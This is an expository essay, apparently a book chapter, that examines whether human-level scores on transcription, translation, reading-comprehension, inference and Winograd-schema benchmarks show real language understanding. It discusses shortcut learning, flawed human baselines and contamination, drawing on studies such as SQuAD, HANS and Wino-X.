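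The paper's figures for transcription are inconsistent. An error of 9.5 percent, a target of 4 percent and an exponent of −0.291 give a requirement of 20 times the original data, but the paper reports 33 times. Its projected dataset of 14 billion characters is also 33 times the original 425 million, so the 33 isn't a simple misprint. A target of 3.4 percent would give 33, so the researchers may have used a different target from the one they printed. Transcription needs the least extra data of the three tasks whether the multiple is 20 or 33.

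Small errors in the exponent matter much more than this mismatch. If the exponent for translation were −0.10 instead of −0.128, the data would have to grow about 4,800 times instead of 750. The same proportional change in the exponent for object recognition would raise the required growth from 80 times to about 275. Translation is the most sensitive because its curve is the flattest. Its exponent is also the least certain, since the Baidu researchers obtained −0.128 by extending the measured curve.

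### What the targets mean

Hestness and colleagues deliberately set the targets beyond human level, based on what experts wanted and on estimates of the lowest error any system could reach. The projections therefore don't show how much data is needed to match human performance. Microsoft had already claimed human parity on all three tasks before the paper came out.

A person's score on these measures is also hard to estimate. The translation error is the share of word pieces (words or parts of words) that the network predicts differently from a reference translation. A professional translator guessing another translator's next word would often choose a different one, and might well miss the 12 percent target even if their own translation was perfect.

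For object recognition, the paper cites the ImageNet organisers for its 5 percent target. Their well-known figure for human error, Karpathy's 5.1 percent, is a top-5 error, but the target is for top-1 error, which is much harder to lower. More than 5 percent of the labels in ImageNet's validation set are wrong, so a system that always named the right object would miss the target, and only a system that had learned to repeat the labellers' mistakes could reach it.

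The curves also depend on how error is measured. With the same networks and photographs, the exponent was −0.309 for top-1 error and −0.488 for top-5 error. Halving the top-1 error would take about nine times the data, while halving the top-5 error would take about four times. A flat curve can therefore reflect strict scoring as well as a hard task, which weakens any comparison between the curves for word pieces, characters and photographs.

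Finally, measured error rates cannot keep falling forever, because some of the error comes from the test. On Switchboard, the linguist's corrections to the reference transcripts lowered the IBM system's error rate from 4.4 to 2.7 percent without any change to the system's output. Many of the corrections concerned contractions, which the old references had always spelled out. Anyone extrapolating the system's learning curve would therefore have been partly predicting errors in the references.

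### Projections of computing power

In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues made similar projections for computing power. They collected 1,058 papers and compared each system's error with the computation it used. They had to leave out speech recognition because too few papers reported the computation.

On ImageNet, by the measure used for the cost estimates, computation rose with roughly the 14th power of the factor by which error fell. Lowering the error from 11.5 to 5 percent would therefore take (11.5/5)^14, or over 100,000, times as much computation. An exponential curve fitted the past results about as well and gave a far higher figure.

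| Benchmark | Error in 2020 | Target | Extra computation, power law | Extra computation, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 11.5% | 5% | 10⁵ times | 10¹³ times |
| WMT 2014, English to French | 54.4% | 30% | 10¹¹ times | 10¹⁸ times |

Even under the power law, training one system to reach the ImageNet target would cost about $100 billion, and the translation target about $1,000 trillion. Thompson and colleagues presented these figures as a warning that current methods could not reach the targets and that "fundamental rearchitecting is needed". They didn't expect anyone to spend such sums.

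The translation target is a poor measure of human-level quality. The error of 54.4 percent appears to be 100 minus the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation. The target error of 30 percent would then require a BLEU score of 70. Two good human translators rarely choose the same words that often, so a system could translate as well as either of them and still fall far short of the target.

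### What happened after the projections

Translation improved without the huge growth in translated text that the Baidu projection seemed to require. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose language model, was usually the best system at WMT in 2025. Such models learn mostly from ordinary text in many languages, whereas the Baidu projection covered only sentences paired with their translations.

They also changed the networks. Baidu's translation network read a sentence one word at a time and carried a memory forward. The transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, relates all the words to one another at once, and it soon replaced the older design. In the 2017 experiments, changing the design raised or lowered the whole curve but did not change its exponent. Translation's curve is so flat that lowering it saves a great deal of data. If a new design cut the error by a fifth at every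 amount of data, a developer would need 131 times the original data to reach the 12 percent target, instead of 750 times.

The Baidu researchers didn't test networks that had first been trained on general text, so we can't tell from their results whether such training also makes the curve steeper. Their starting point is clearly obsolete, though, because a model already trained on text in both languages needs far fewer example translations to reach a given quality.

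For transcription, a system has since been trained on more than the projected amount of data. Baidu's curve came from about 12,000 hours of speech, and the projection was for 33 times that, or roughly 400,000 hours. Three years later, OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours. Whisper matched or beat ordinary listeners in noise, which fits the forecast that more data would bring large gains. This isn't a clean test of the forecast, because Whisper also had a newer design and its recordings came from the web in many languages, with transcripts of uneven quality.

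The data formula failed most clearly on object recognition. Hestness and colleagues mention that Google had already trained image classifiers on 300 times as many pictures as earlier datasets held, far more than the 81-fold growth in their projection. Yet the best ImageNet system of 2021 had a top-1 error of 9 percent, and the best of 2022 was only 0.1 percentage points better, according to the Stanford HAI interview *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation*. The formula assumes that added data is of the same kind, but Google's extra pictures had different and less reliable labels. By 2021, wrong labels in ImageNet itself also left little room for improvement.

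The stall fits Thompson and colleagues' view that the 5 percent target was out of reach. But they attribute the difficulty to the computing power required, and more computing power would not correct wrong labels.

### Relative difficulty and dates

Learning curves did better at ranking the tasks, with translation projected to be by far the most demanding. Hestness and colleagues estimated that a single pass through the projected data would take one processor 84 days for object recognition, 93 days for transcription and about 16,000 days, or 44 years, for translation. On the stricter tests, machines matched people on the original ImageNet photographs in 2020, on Switchboard by 2022 and finally in translation in 2025.

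This is a modest success, because a random guess would put the right task last a third of the time, and Microsoft's claims had already come in that order before 2019. Unlike the dates of those claims, the ranking did show that translation systems were learning less from each doubling of their data, so their developers had more to gain from a new method than from more translated sentences.

The curves could not predict dates because their formula does not include time, so a forecaster also has to guess how fast datasets will grow. If they had doubled every year from 2019, translation would have had its 750-fold increase in data by mid-2028. If they had grown tenfold each year, it would have had it by late 2021. An exponent of −0.10 would move the mid-2028 date to 2031. All of these dates also assume that nobody finds a better method, which is the assumption that failed.

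The machine learning researchers surveyed in 2016 used no formula, but their dates were more accurate. Their median forecasts for transcription and translation both fell in 2024, and machines had met both milestones by 2025. Under the Baidu projection, by contrast, translation would need more than twenty times as much data growth as transcription.

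## Reading and inference tests: human-level scores without the tested skill

Machines now transcribe and translate as well as people on many tests, so it is tempting to conclude that they understand language. The argument usually runs like this:

1. People need to understand language to do this task.
2. The system scores as well as people do.
3. Nothing could score that well without the understanding that people use.
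4. Therefore the system understands language.

The argument depends on the third step, which people rarely state. A person needs some grasp of numbers to do long division. A pocket calculator does it better than almost anyone, yet few people would say it understands numbers.

Reading and inference tests are a good check on the argument because researchers designed them to measure understanding more directly than transcription or translation does. Between 2018 and 2021, systems passed the human scores on the best-known tests. Later analysis showed that some of those human scores were too low, and experiments showed that systems had relied on shortcuts, such as matching words or looking for "not".

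### SQuAD and the announcements of January 2018

*SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) introduced the most famous of these tests. Crowdworkers wrote 107,785 questions about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles. The answer to each question is a run of words in the paragraph, so a system only has to choose where the answer starts and ends. For example, one paragraph mentions water vapour that falls under gravity, and the answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity".

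SQuAD has two scores. Exact match is the percentage of answers identical to one that a crowdworker gave, ignoring punctuation and articles. F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the system's words that are in the crowdworker's answer, and recall is the share of the crowdworker's words that are in the system's answer. If the crowdworker's answer is "monsoon trough" and the system's is "movement of the monsoon trough", precision is 2/4 (not counting "the"), recall is 2/2 and F1 is 0.67, but the exact-match score is zero.

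In January 2018 Alibaba reported an exact-match score of 82.44 and Microsoft reported 82.65, compared with 82.30 for people. Alibaba said this was the first time a machine had beaten a real person in such a contest, according to Fortune's *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018). Microsoft also described its system as the first to match people.

SQuAD's test set has about 10,000 questions, so Alibaba's system was ahead by roughly 14 questions and Microsoft's by 35. Both leads were smaller than the standard error of a score on that many questions, which is about 0.4 points, or 40 questions. The result also depended on the choice of measure. People often lose an exact match by including an unnecessary word, which lowers their F1 score less. No system passed the human F1 score of 91.2 until September 2018, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021).

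The human score was a rough estimate. At least three crowdworkers answered each test question, and Rajpurkar and colleagues scored one of these answers against the others. A system could match any of the answers, including the one used as the human answer, so it had one more chance to be right than the human did. The researchers paid the crowdworkers $9 an hour and recommended a pace of five questions every two minutes, or 24 seconds each.

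Some questions were also unclear. Full Fact's *Are computers getting better than humans at reading?* (2018) cites a question about the home of the Scottish Parliament. One person answered "Edinburgh" and two answered "Scottish Parliament building", which lowered the human score even though nobody had misread the passage.

Another team measured human performance differently and got a much lower figure. *NewsQA* (2016) reports a human F1 of 80.7 on SQuAD, while Rajpurkar and colleagues had reported 90.5. The best system in July 2017 scored 84.7, already above the lower baseline, but machines took another 14 months to pass the official one.

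These problems weaken the claim that the systems read as well as people, and even people may not need much understanding to do well on SQuAD. James Vincent's article in The Verge, *No, machines can't read better than humans* (2018), discusses the question "Whose authority did Luther's theology oppose?" The passage says that his theology challenged the authority and office of the Pope. A reader who didn't know what "authority" or "theology" meant could still find the answer, just as anyone can tell from "the blick challenged the florp of the Zane" whose florp the blick opposed.

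Percy Liang, one of SQuAD's creators, told Vincent that even elementary school reading tests are harder because they include questions about why somebody did something. He also described a typical shortcut, in which a system asked when someone was born can detect the word "when" and look for a date.

### Adding one sentence to the passage

If a system finds answers by matching words, a sentence that shares words with the question but doesn't answer it should mislead the system. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested this on 16 published systems. They made the misleading sentences in four steps:

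1. A program changed names, numbers and some other words in the question. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" became a question about NBC and foreign distribution.
2. It chose a fake answer of the right type, in this case "Central Park".
3. It combined the two into a statement, "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Crowdworkers corrected the grammar and removed any sentence that contradicted the true answer.

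Jia and Liang added the sentence to the end of the passage. The systems' average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4. For four of the systems, 96.6 percent of the wrong answers to questions they had previously answered correctly came from the added sentence.

People did much better, though the main experiment exaggerated their errors. Jia and Liang tried up to five added sentences on each question and kept the worst result, so ordinary human slips also counted. When they added one randomly chosen sentence instead, human F1 fell by only 3.4 points, from 92.6 to 89.2, while the 16 systems lost an average of 29 points.

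This is strong evidence against the argument's unstated step. The original scores were real, but the systems could not have reached them by understanding the questions as people do, because people hardly noticed the change. The weakness did not show up on the original test, as with the ImageNet networks that lost accuracy on new photographs.

This experiment did not include the systems that Alibaba and Microsoft announced six months later. Those systems may have been less affected by the added sentences, although Pranav Rajpurkar told Vincent that they too relied on pattern matching. Microsoft later acknowledged that systems of this kind did less well on specialised documents.

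SQuAD's organisers made the test harder in 2018 by adding more than 50,000 questions that look answerable but have no answer in the passage. Systems passed the human score on this version in ten months.

### GLUE, SuperGLUE and their human baselines

A system built for one task might succeed through a trick that works only there. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) therefore combined nine existing English tasks into the *GLUE* benchmark. The tasks included judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a review is positive and whether two questions mean the same thing. Some had little training data, which favoured systems that could apply what they had learned elsewhere.

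The human baseline for GLUE was deliberately modest. For *Human vs. Muppet*, Nangia and Bowman (2019) gave non-experts brief instructions and 20 examples of each task. The non-experts averaged 87.1, compared with 83.9 for the best system on 24 May 2019. A Microsoft system passed the human average the following month, but systems could train on thousands of examples for most of the tasks.

The harder successor, SuperGLUE, appeared in 2019. By 2021 systems from Google, Microsoft and Baidu had also passed its human baseline, according to *Deep Transfer Learning & Beyond* (2021). The table gives scores from *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023), with the best result on each task among the five leading systems.

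| Task | What the reader decides | People | Best system |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | The answer to a yes-or-no question about a passage | 89.0 | 92.4 |
| CB | Whether a text implies a statement embedded in it | 95.8 | 98.6 |
| COPA | Which of two events is the cause or effect of another | 100.0 | 99.4 |
| MultiRC | Which proposed answers to a question are right | 81.8 | 89.6 |
| ReCoRD | Which name fills a gap in a statement about a news story | 91.7 | 96.4 |
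| RTE | Whether one text implies another | 93.6 | 96.0 |
| WiC | Whether a word has the same sense in two sentences | 80.0 | 77.7 |
| WSC | Which noun a pronoun refers to | 100.0 | 98.6 |

Machines outscore people on five of these eight tasks and on one of the benchmark's two additional diagnostic sets. Declerck and colleagues argue that these leads don't justify calling the machines "superhuman", because on most tasks people answered a random sample of 100 questions while machines answered the whole test. On BoolQ, the human sample was 3 percent of the test. The human score of 89 percent, estimated from 100 questions, has a standard error of about 3.1 points, so the machines' lead of 3.4 points could easily be chance.

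Pay and care also varied. Crowdworkers earned an average of $3.60 an hour on ReCoRD, and nobody reported the pay for MultiRC, where people got 18 percent of the answers wrong. Some of those errors came from faults in the answer key. For a question about what changes an object's motion, the key marks "Mass of the object" as true and "The object's mass" as false. A reader who sees that the two answers mean the same thing will get one of them wrong, while a system may learn patterns in the training data that match the key's mistakes.

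Some flaws favoured the humans. *SuperGLUE* (2019) reports that for six of the ten tasks, the organisers trained crowdworkers, kept those who scored at or above the median, and took the majority vote of five. If five people are each right 80 percent of the time and make independent errors, their majority vote is right 94 percent of the time. So the "human" score on these tasks was probably higher than a typical person's. On WiC the researchers averaged individual scores instead, and the human score of 80 might have been much higher with a vote.

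Declerck and colleagues conclude that there was no real evidence of superhuman performance, but also that nobody had shown people to be better. A fair comparison might have put the machines slightly ahead or slightly behind. Either way, they would have been close to human level, so criticism of the baselines doesn't by itself refute the argument that the machines understood what they read.

### Inference questions without the premise

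Stronger evidence comes from tests of inference, which appear in both GLUE and SuperGLUE. The system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither (the "neutral" label). The task should require reading the premise.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, showed that a simple program often could. One premise in SNLI, a large inference dataset, describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. A crowdworker wrote one hypothesis for each label:

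- There are at least three people on a loading dock.
- A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family.
- A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks.

The labels are fairly easy to guess from the hypotheses alone. Crowdworkers often wrote a true statement by making the premise vaguer, for example with "at least", a neutral one by adding a purpose the premise doesn't mention, and a contradiction by adding "not". Their instructions may have encouraged these habits, since the sample answers described two running dogs as "animals outdoors" for the true statement and had puppies running "to catch a stick" for the neutral one.

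Gururangan and colleagues trained a basic text classifier on the hypotheses without the premises. It chose the right label for 67 percent of SNLI examples and about 53 percent of those in MultiNLI, a more varied dataset. Always choosing the most common label would have given the right answer about 35 percent of the time.

The classifier's success without the premise proves that part of the test doesn't require inference, but not that the leading systems used the same clues. To check, the researchers separated the questions that the classifier got right from those it got wrong. On SNLI, the best of three leading systems scored 93.4 percent on the first group and 72.7 percent on the second, so its overall score of 86.5 percent exaggerated its ability. Still, 72.7 percent is far above guessing, so the system evidently made some use of the premise.

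Inference questions written by language models also contain clues to the answer. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers could often label such questions without the premise.

### HANS: when shared words mislead

McCoy and his colleagues designed a test to find out whether systems were using the shortcut of assuming that a sentence implies anything made from the same words. A system using this shortcut would correctly judge that "The judge was paid by the actor" implies that the actor paid the judge. But it would wrongly judge that "The actor was paid by the judge" implies this too.

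*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a set of 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. The shortcut gives the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the rest. HANS tests three versions of it: accepting any hypothesis made up of words from the premise, any that repeats a run of neighbouring words from the premise, or any that repeats a complete clause. A system using the clause version would wrongly conclude from "If the artist slept, the actor ran" that the artist slept.

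BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, was among the best systems at the time. After training on MultiNLI, it scored 84 percent on that dataset's own test. The table shows its accuracy on HANS in percent.

| Shortcut | Pairs where the shortcut works | Pairs where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Same words | 95 | 16 |
| Run of neighbouring words | 99 | 4 |
| Complete clause | 98 | 16 |

BERT's average across the six groups is 55 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, but it got that score by nearly always answering that the hypothesis followed, as a system using the shortcuts would.

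Little in BERT's training data penalized the same-words shortcut. In MultiNLI's training set, 2,158 examples fit the shortcut and only 261 contradict it, so a system that relied on it would be right in 89 percent of these cases. About half of the 261 exceptions have a negative word such as "not" in the premise only, and a system could handle those by also treating such words as a sign of contradiction.

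Three linguists who had never heard of HANS averaged 97 percent on a sample, while crowdworkers averaged 76 percent. The crowdworkers did about equally well when the hypothesis followed from the premise (75 percent) and when it didn't (77 percent), so the shortcuts are unlikely to explain their mistakes.

### The argument task

BERT's most surprising result was on a test of reasoning about arguments. Each question gives a claim, a reason for it and two possible background assumptions, and the system has to pick the assumption that makes the reason support the claim. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right assumption is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

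*The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017) describes a test that its creators thought nobody could solve just by looking at the words. It reports that a simple language model did no better than chance. BERT's best run later reached 77 percent, close to the 79.8 percent average of people without training in the task, but well below the 90.9 percent that trained people scored.

Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, doubted that BERT knew enough about monopolies and search engines to do this. They found that the word "not" was a clue to the right answer. In 64 percent of the questions, "not" appeared in only one of the two assumptions, and in those questions the assumption with "not" was right 61 percent of the time. Someone who always chose that assumption and guessed on the remaining questions would get about 57 percent right.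 Other words and pairs of words gave further clues.

They then trained BERT with parts of the argument missing. Finally, they added a second version of every question that negated the claim, which swapped the right and wrong assumptions. For example, if the claim is that Google is a harmful monopoly even though people can choose not to use it, the right assumption is that all other search engines redirect to Google. With both versions included, every word in the assumptions appeared equally often in right and wrong answers. The table gives BERT's accuracy in percent over repeated training runs.

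| What BERT saw | Best run | Median run |
|---|---|---|
| The whole argument | 77.0 | 71.2 |
| The assumptions only | 71.2 | 67.5 |
| The assumptions and the reason | 75.0 | 57.4 |
| The assumptions and the claim | 73.2 | 50.3 |
| The whole argument, with the clues balanced | 53.3 | 50.5 |

Niven and Kao account for BERT's full 77 percent by adding up the clues, with 71 points from the assumptions, about 4 more from the reason and 2 more from the claim. This sum is not very convincing because it compares the best runs, and in the median runs adding the reason or the claim lowered BERT's score. The last row is much better evidence, because it shows that BERT did no better than chance once the clues were balanced, although the arguments were no harder for someone who understood them.

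Niven and Kao conclude that BERT had learned nothing about understanding arguments. That fairly describes what it learned from this dataset, which had only 1,210 training examples. But the result doesn't rule out that BERT, or a larger system of the same design, could have learned more from better data.

### Repairing the failures, and people's own shortcuts

Retraining can reduce such failures, but the improvement may not carry over to slightly different tests. Jia and Liang retrained one system on passages with misleading sentences, and its F1 on the altered test rose from 34.8 to 70.4. When they put the misleading sentence at the start of the passage and used different fake answers, the retrained system scored only 39.2, compared with 34.3 without retraining. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to distrust certain answers.

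McCoy and colleagues had more success when they added 30,000 HANS-like examples to BERT's training data, an increase of 8 percent. Its accuracy on HANS rose to nearly 100 percent. To find out whether it had merely memorised the templates, they repeated the training with some types of sentence left out. BERT still correctly rejected every inference like the one from "The senators mentioned the artist" to "The artist mentioned the senators", a type it had not trained on.

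But BERT got every example of another type wrong. It classified "The authors were supported by the tourists" as not implying that the tourists supported the authors. The repair had removed one shortcut, but the training data still included many passive premises with hypotheses that did not follow from them, and BERT had probably learned a new shortcut of rejecting any hypothesis after a passive premise.

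On a separate set of comparisons, such as whether one animal is nastier than another, the extra training raised accuracy from 28 to 73 percent for short sentences where the shortcut fails, but only from 26 to 33 percent for long ones. The improvement on material unlike HANS suggests that the training data was much of the problem. McCoy and colleagues point out that BERT had probably learned to tell subjects from objects before it was trained on MultiNLI. Its training had not required it to use that knowledge for inference.

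Researchers have also tried to reduce models' reliance on shortcuts without writing new examples. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) describes a method that gives less weight in training to questions whose answers a model can guess from the hypothesis alone. The system relied less on clues in the hypothesis, and its accuracy on SNLI was 0.2 points higher than without the method. Accuracy on the original test is therefore almost no guide to whether the method worked.

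People use shortcuts too. McCoy and colleagues cite a 2001 experiment that used the sentence "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic". When asked whether Jerry had played the violin, some readers said yes, although the sentence means only that he played while the violin gathered dust. These readers presumably understood English, so a single error of this kind can't prove that a machine understands nothing.

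However, people can usually recover when someone points out the mistake, and they rarely depend on one shortcut for a whole task. The best evidence against understanding is that a system has nothing to fall back on when a shortcut fails. BERT's accuracy fell to chance on the balanced argument test and to zero on parts of HANS, so the case against it on the argument task is strong. The case against the SNLI systems is weaker because they still got most of the harder questions right.

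### Newer models on the old tests

All of these systems are obsolete. Researchers trained most of them separately for each test, which gave them ample opportunity to learn clues peculiar to its dataset. General-purpose language models can answer the same kinds of questions from instructions alone, so they have less opportunity to learn such clues.

Declerck and colleagues cite early tests from 2023 in which ChatGPT, without training on the tasks, scored 86.8 on BoolQ, 85.2 on RTE and 64.6 on WiC, below both people and the specialised systems. On COPA, where guessing gives 50, it scored only 58. Yet ChatGPT, unlike the specialised systems, could hold a conversation on almost any subject. Low scores are evidently no more reliable than high ones as a measure of general language ability, and may reflect the wording of the instructions or an unfamiliar answer format.

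Developers now seldom report scores on SQuAD, GLUE, SuperGLUE or HANS, because other tests separate the leading models better. Current models would very probably do much better than BERT on HANS. In 2025, the best systems outscored a translation agency at translating English into Czech, which would be hard to do while confusing who did what to whom, because Czech marks this with word endings. This evidence is indirect, since BERT also captured some grammar that it failed to use for inference.

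A perfect score on SQuAD would be hard to interpret today because current models have probably trained on much of it. Its passages come from Wikipedia, and most of its questions and answers have been public since 2016.

### Contamination and construct validity

Contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in a system's training data, can greatly raise a score. Declerck and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which the language model BART answered questions from memory on WebQuestions, a test of factual knowledge. BART got 76 percent right when the questions had also appeared in its training data, but less than 2 percent when neither the question nor the answer had. The overall score therefore depended heavily on how much of the test was familiar. The drop doesn't show that BART misunderstood the questions, since a person can't recall a fact they have never encountered either.

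Even an uncontaminated test may measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) criticises the construct validity of GLUE and SuperGLUE. Their creators presented them as general evaluations of language understanding, which implies that success on their particular tasks is progress towards understanding as a whole, but nobody had shown that these tasks covered the subject.

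*Measuring what Matters* (2025), by Bean and colleagues, reviews 445 articles that introduced or used benchmarks for language models. The researchers write that a high score on a test of "intelligence" may be irrelevant or even misleading if the test has low construct validity. Many of the benchmarks had unclear or disputed definitions of what they measured, according to a summary of the review in *EvalSafetyGap* (2026). About 27 percent relied at least partly on convenience sampling, which means using whatever questions were easiest to get. Only 16 percent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

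These figures describe research articles from 2018 to 2024, so newer benchmarks may be better. A poorly reported benchmark, such as one without error bars, may still measure what it is supposed to, but its users have less reason to believe that it does.

### Benchmark scores and real work

One way to check construct validity is to see whether scores predict performance outside the test. *EvalSafetyGap* treats construct validity as separate from reliability, because a benchmark can give the same score every time and still leave out much of the ability it is supposed to measure. Suppose two models tie on an index that combines many benchmarks, and an employer gives both the same 100 tasks from its own work. If one completes 80 to the employer's standard and the other completes 60, the index doesn't capture a difference that matters for that work.

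Such a gap would not measure how well either model understands what it reads, since most jobs require judgement and persistence as well as language. Current models are also far more capable than the systems that passed SQuAD, and can attempt work that nobody would have given to BERT. But an employer choosing between the two models by their index scores would have no reason to expect the gap.

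## Whether translating well requires understanding

The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel argued in 1960 that computers could not match human translators, because translating well requires knowing a good deal about the world. If he was right about that requirement, success at translation might be better evidence of understanding than success on a reading test. At WMT 2025 the best systems outscored translation agencies in nine of 15 language pairs, so either machines have acquired the knowledge he had in mind, or translating well takes less of it than he thought.

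### "The box was in the pen"

The example in Bar-Hillel's *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960) is a very short story. Little John looks for his toy box and finds it, and we read that "The box was in the pen." Bar-Hillel assumed that "pen" has only two meanings, a writing tool and an enclosure where small children play. His argument has four premises and a conclusion:

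1. Most languages have different words for the two kinds of pen, so a translator has to choose between them.
2. The neighbouring words don't settle the choice.
3. Readers choose correctly because they know that a toy box is too big to fit in a writing pen and small enough to fit in a playpen.
4. Nobody can give a computer this sort of knowledge.
5. Therefore fully automatic translation cannot be as good as a qualified translator's.

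He supported the second premise with another pair of sentences. A program that links "pen" with "inkstand" will correctly choose the writing-tool sense of "pen" in "The pen was in the inkstand", but will wrongly choose the same sense in "The inkstand was in the pen".

Colleagues usually objected to the fourth premise, asking why engineers couldn't simply supply the missing facts. Bar-Hillel replied that the machine would need a "universal encyclopedia", which he called "utterly chimerical". The encyclopedia would be enormous, and the machine would also have to infer facts from it. Someone who knows that a room has exactly eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. People infer such facts when they need them, but nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine do the same.

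Bar-Hillel admitted he had no idea how often such sentences occur, and that a whole scientific article might contain none. But he thought a translation service would still need a human editor if such sentences occurred sometimes. This standard is stricter than parity, since qualified translators also make mistakes. A system can match their average quality and still get some "pen" sentences wrong. Margaret Masterman (1959), replying to an earlier version of the argument, had a lower goal and argued that "reasonably idiomatic" machine translation was feasible.

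The fourth premise has turned out to be false, or at least much too strong. In 1949 the mathematician Warren Weaver suggested that a machine could work out a word's meaning by looking at enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel answered that this works only for intelligent readers, who already know a lot. Modern language models use the surrounding words roughly as Weaver proposed, but only after training on enormous amounts of text. That training supplies much of the knowledge Bar-Hillel wanted from an encyclopedia, without anyone having to list the facts.

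His second premise, that translators need knowledge of the world, is weaker than it looks, because a program could guess "playpen" just from the words "Little John" and "toy". Current models have probably also trained on discussions of this famous sentence, so a correct translation would be very little evidence that they have such knowledge. A better test would use many new sentences in which associations between words don't help.

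### Winograd schemas

The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed such a test in 2010 and named it after Terry Winograd, whose MIT doctoral thesis had an example about translation. In one version of Winograd's sentence, city councilmen refuse some women a permit for a demonstration because "they" feared violence; in the other, because "they" advocated violence. French translates "they" as *ils* (masculine) or *elles* (feminine), so a translator has to decide whom "they" refers to. *Winograd Schemas and Machine Translation* (Davis 2016) explains that Winograd later changed "women" to "demonstrators", which made the example clearer but lost the point about translation.

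A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that are identical except for a word or short phrase, which changes what a pronoun refers to. In one of Davis's pairs, two men, Fred and George, knock at the apartment of two women, Jane and Susan. One sentence ends "but they did not answer" and the other "but they did not get an answer".

In the first sentence "they" are the women, because people inside an apartment answer the door, and the French pronoun must be *elles*. In the second, "they" are the men who knocked, and the pronoun must be *ils*. The sentences differ only in their last few words, so a program that relies on the names, the word order or the nearest noun will choose the same pronoun both times and get exactly one right. It would score 50 percent if each sentence were graded separately, but zero if a point required getting both sentences in a pair right.

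The translation systems of July 2016 were far from solving this. Google, Microsoft and Yandex all translated "The girls sang a song and they danced" with the masculine *ils*, although the girls are the only people in the sentence. Davis could not construct any English sentence for which a system used the feminine plural, *elles*. The masculine is probably much more common in text, because French also uses it for mixed groups, so always choosing it was reasonable for a system that couldn't tell which was correct.

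### The 2016 contest and the defeat of the test

The first Winograd contest took place the same month, with a prize of $25,000 for any system that scored at least 90 percent and came within 5 points of the human score. Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz report in *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16* that the six entries scored between 32 and 58 percent on 60 questions about pronouns, even after the organisers corrected for a punctuation problem. Some questions had three possible answers, so guessing would have scored somewhat below 50 percent. No entry qualified for the second round, which would have used real Winograd schemas. *Human tests of materials for the Winograd Schema Challenge 2016* reports that 21 people gave the intended answer 91 percent of the time when the organisers tested their material beforehand.

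Machines reached 90 percent three years later. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, give the main dates.

| Date | Test | Best score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| July 2016 | 60 contest questions | 58 |
| May 2019 | 273 published schema sentences | 72.5 |
| June 2019 | The version in the GLUE benchmark | 89.0 |
| November 2019 | 273 published schema sentences | 90.1 |

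The winning systems were language models trained on large amounts of general text and then on thousands of pronoun questions. Kocijan and colleagues, two of whom helped build the test, conclude that it measured common sense much less well than they had hoped. They had assumed that because people use common sense to solve the schemas, a machine would have to as well.

Some of the schemas were also flawed. In one, Joe has sold his house and bought a new one, and "will be moving out of it on Thursday". A program could solve this by counting phrases, because a Google search found 481,000 results for moving out of an old house and two for moving out of a new one. Annotators found that similar associations revealed the answer in 37 of the 273 sentences. Those 37 are too few to explain a score of 90 percent, but Kocijan and colleagues cite a study in which accuracy dropped significantly once researchers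 tightened the scoring and removed other clues.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in 2011 that the contest would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" that solved the schemas without solving the problem of understanding. Kocijan and colleagues say he was right. I am less sure that "techniques" is the right word, because the decisive step was training on general text, and the same approach later produced models that can do far more than resolve pronouns.

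### Translation systems on the same kind of sentence

Two years after language models had beaten the test in English, *Wino-X* (Emelin and Sennrich, 2021) tried similar sentences on systems built only for translation. German has three words for "it", and the right one depends on the gender of the noun. If a trophy (*die Trophäe*) doesn't fit into a suitcase (*der Koffer*) because "it" is too large, the translation needs *sie*, for the trophy. If "it" is too small, the translation needs *er*, for the suitcase.

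The researchers gave each network two translations that differed only in the pronoun and checked which one it assigned the higher probability. Nine networks translating into German, French or Russian assigned the higher probability to the correct translation between 49.6 and 51.1 percent of the time, which is no better than chance. Bilingual people got 84 to 88 percent right on a sample. Blanking out the word that decides the answer, such as "large" or "small", made little difference to the probability of the right pronoun. The networks mostly gave the higher probability to whichever gender was more common in their training data.

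One of the networks scored 50.9 percent. It came from Facebook's 2019 entry to WMT, whose translations into German the organisers had called superhuman. A system could therefore be rated highly for translating news without being able to make the kind of inference Bar-Hillel thought essential, presumably because news rarely requires it.

Such systems also had trouble choosing between the senses of a word. *Code-Switching with Word Senses for Pretraining in Neural Machine Translation* (2023) reports that a translation network translated ambiguous verbs into a good Italian word only 15 percent of the time, rising to 18 percent after training that included information about word senses. The test deliberately uses difficult words, so these figures don't describe ordinary text.

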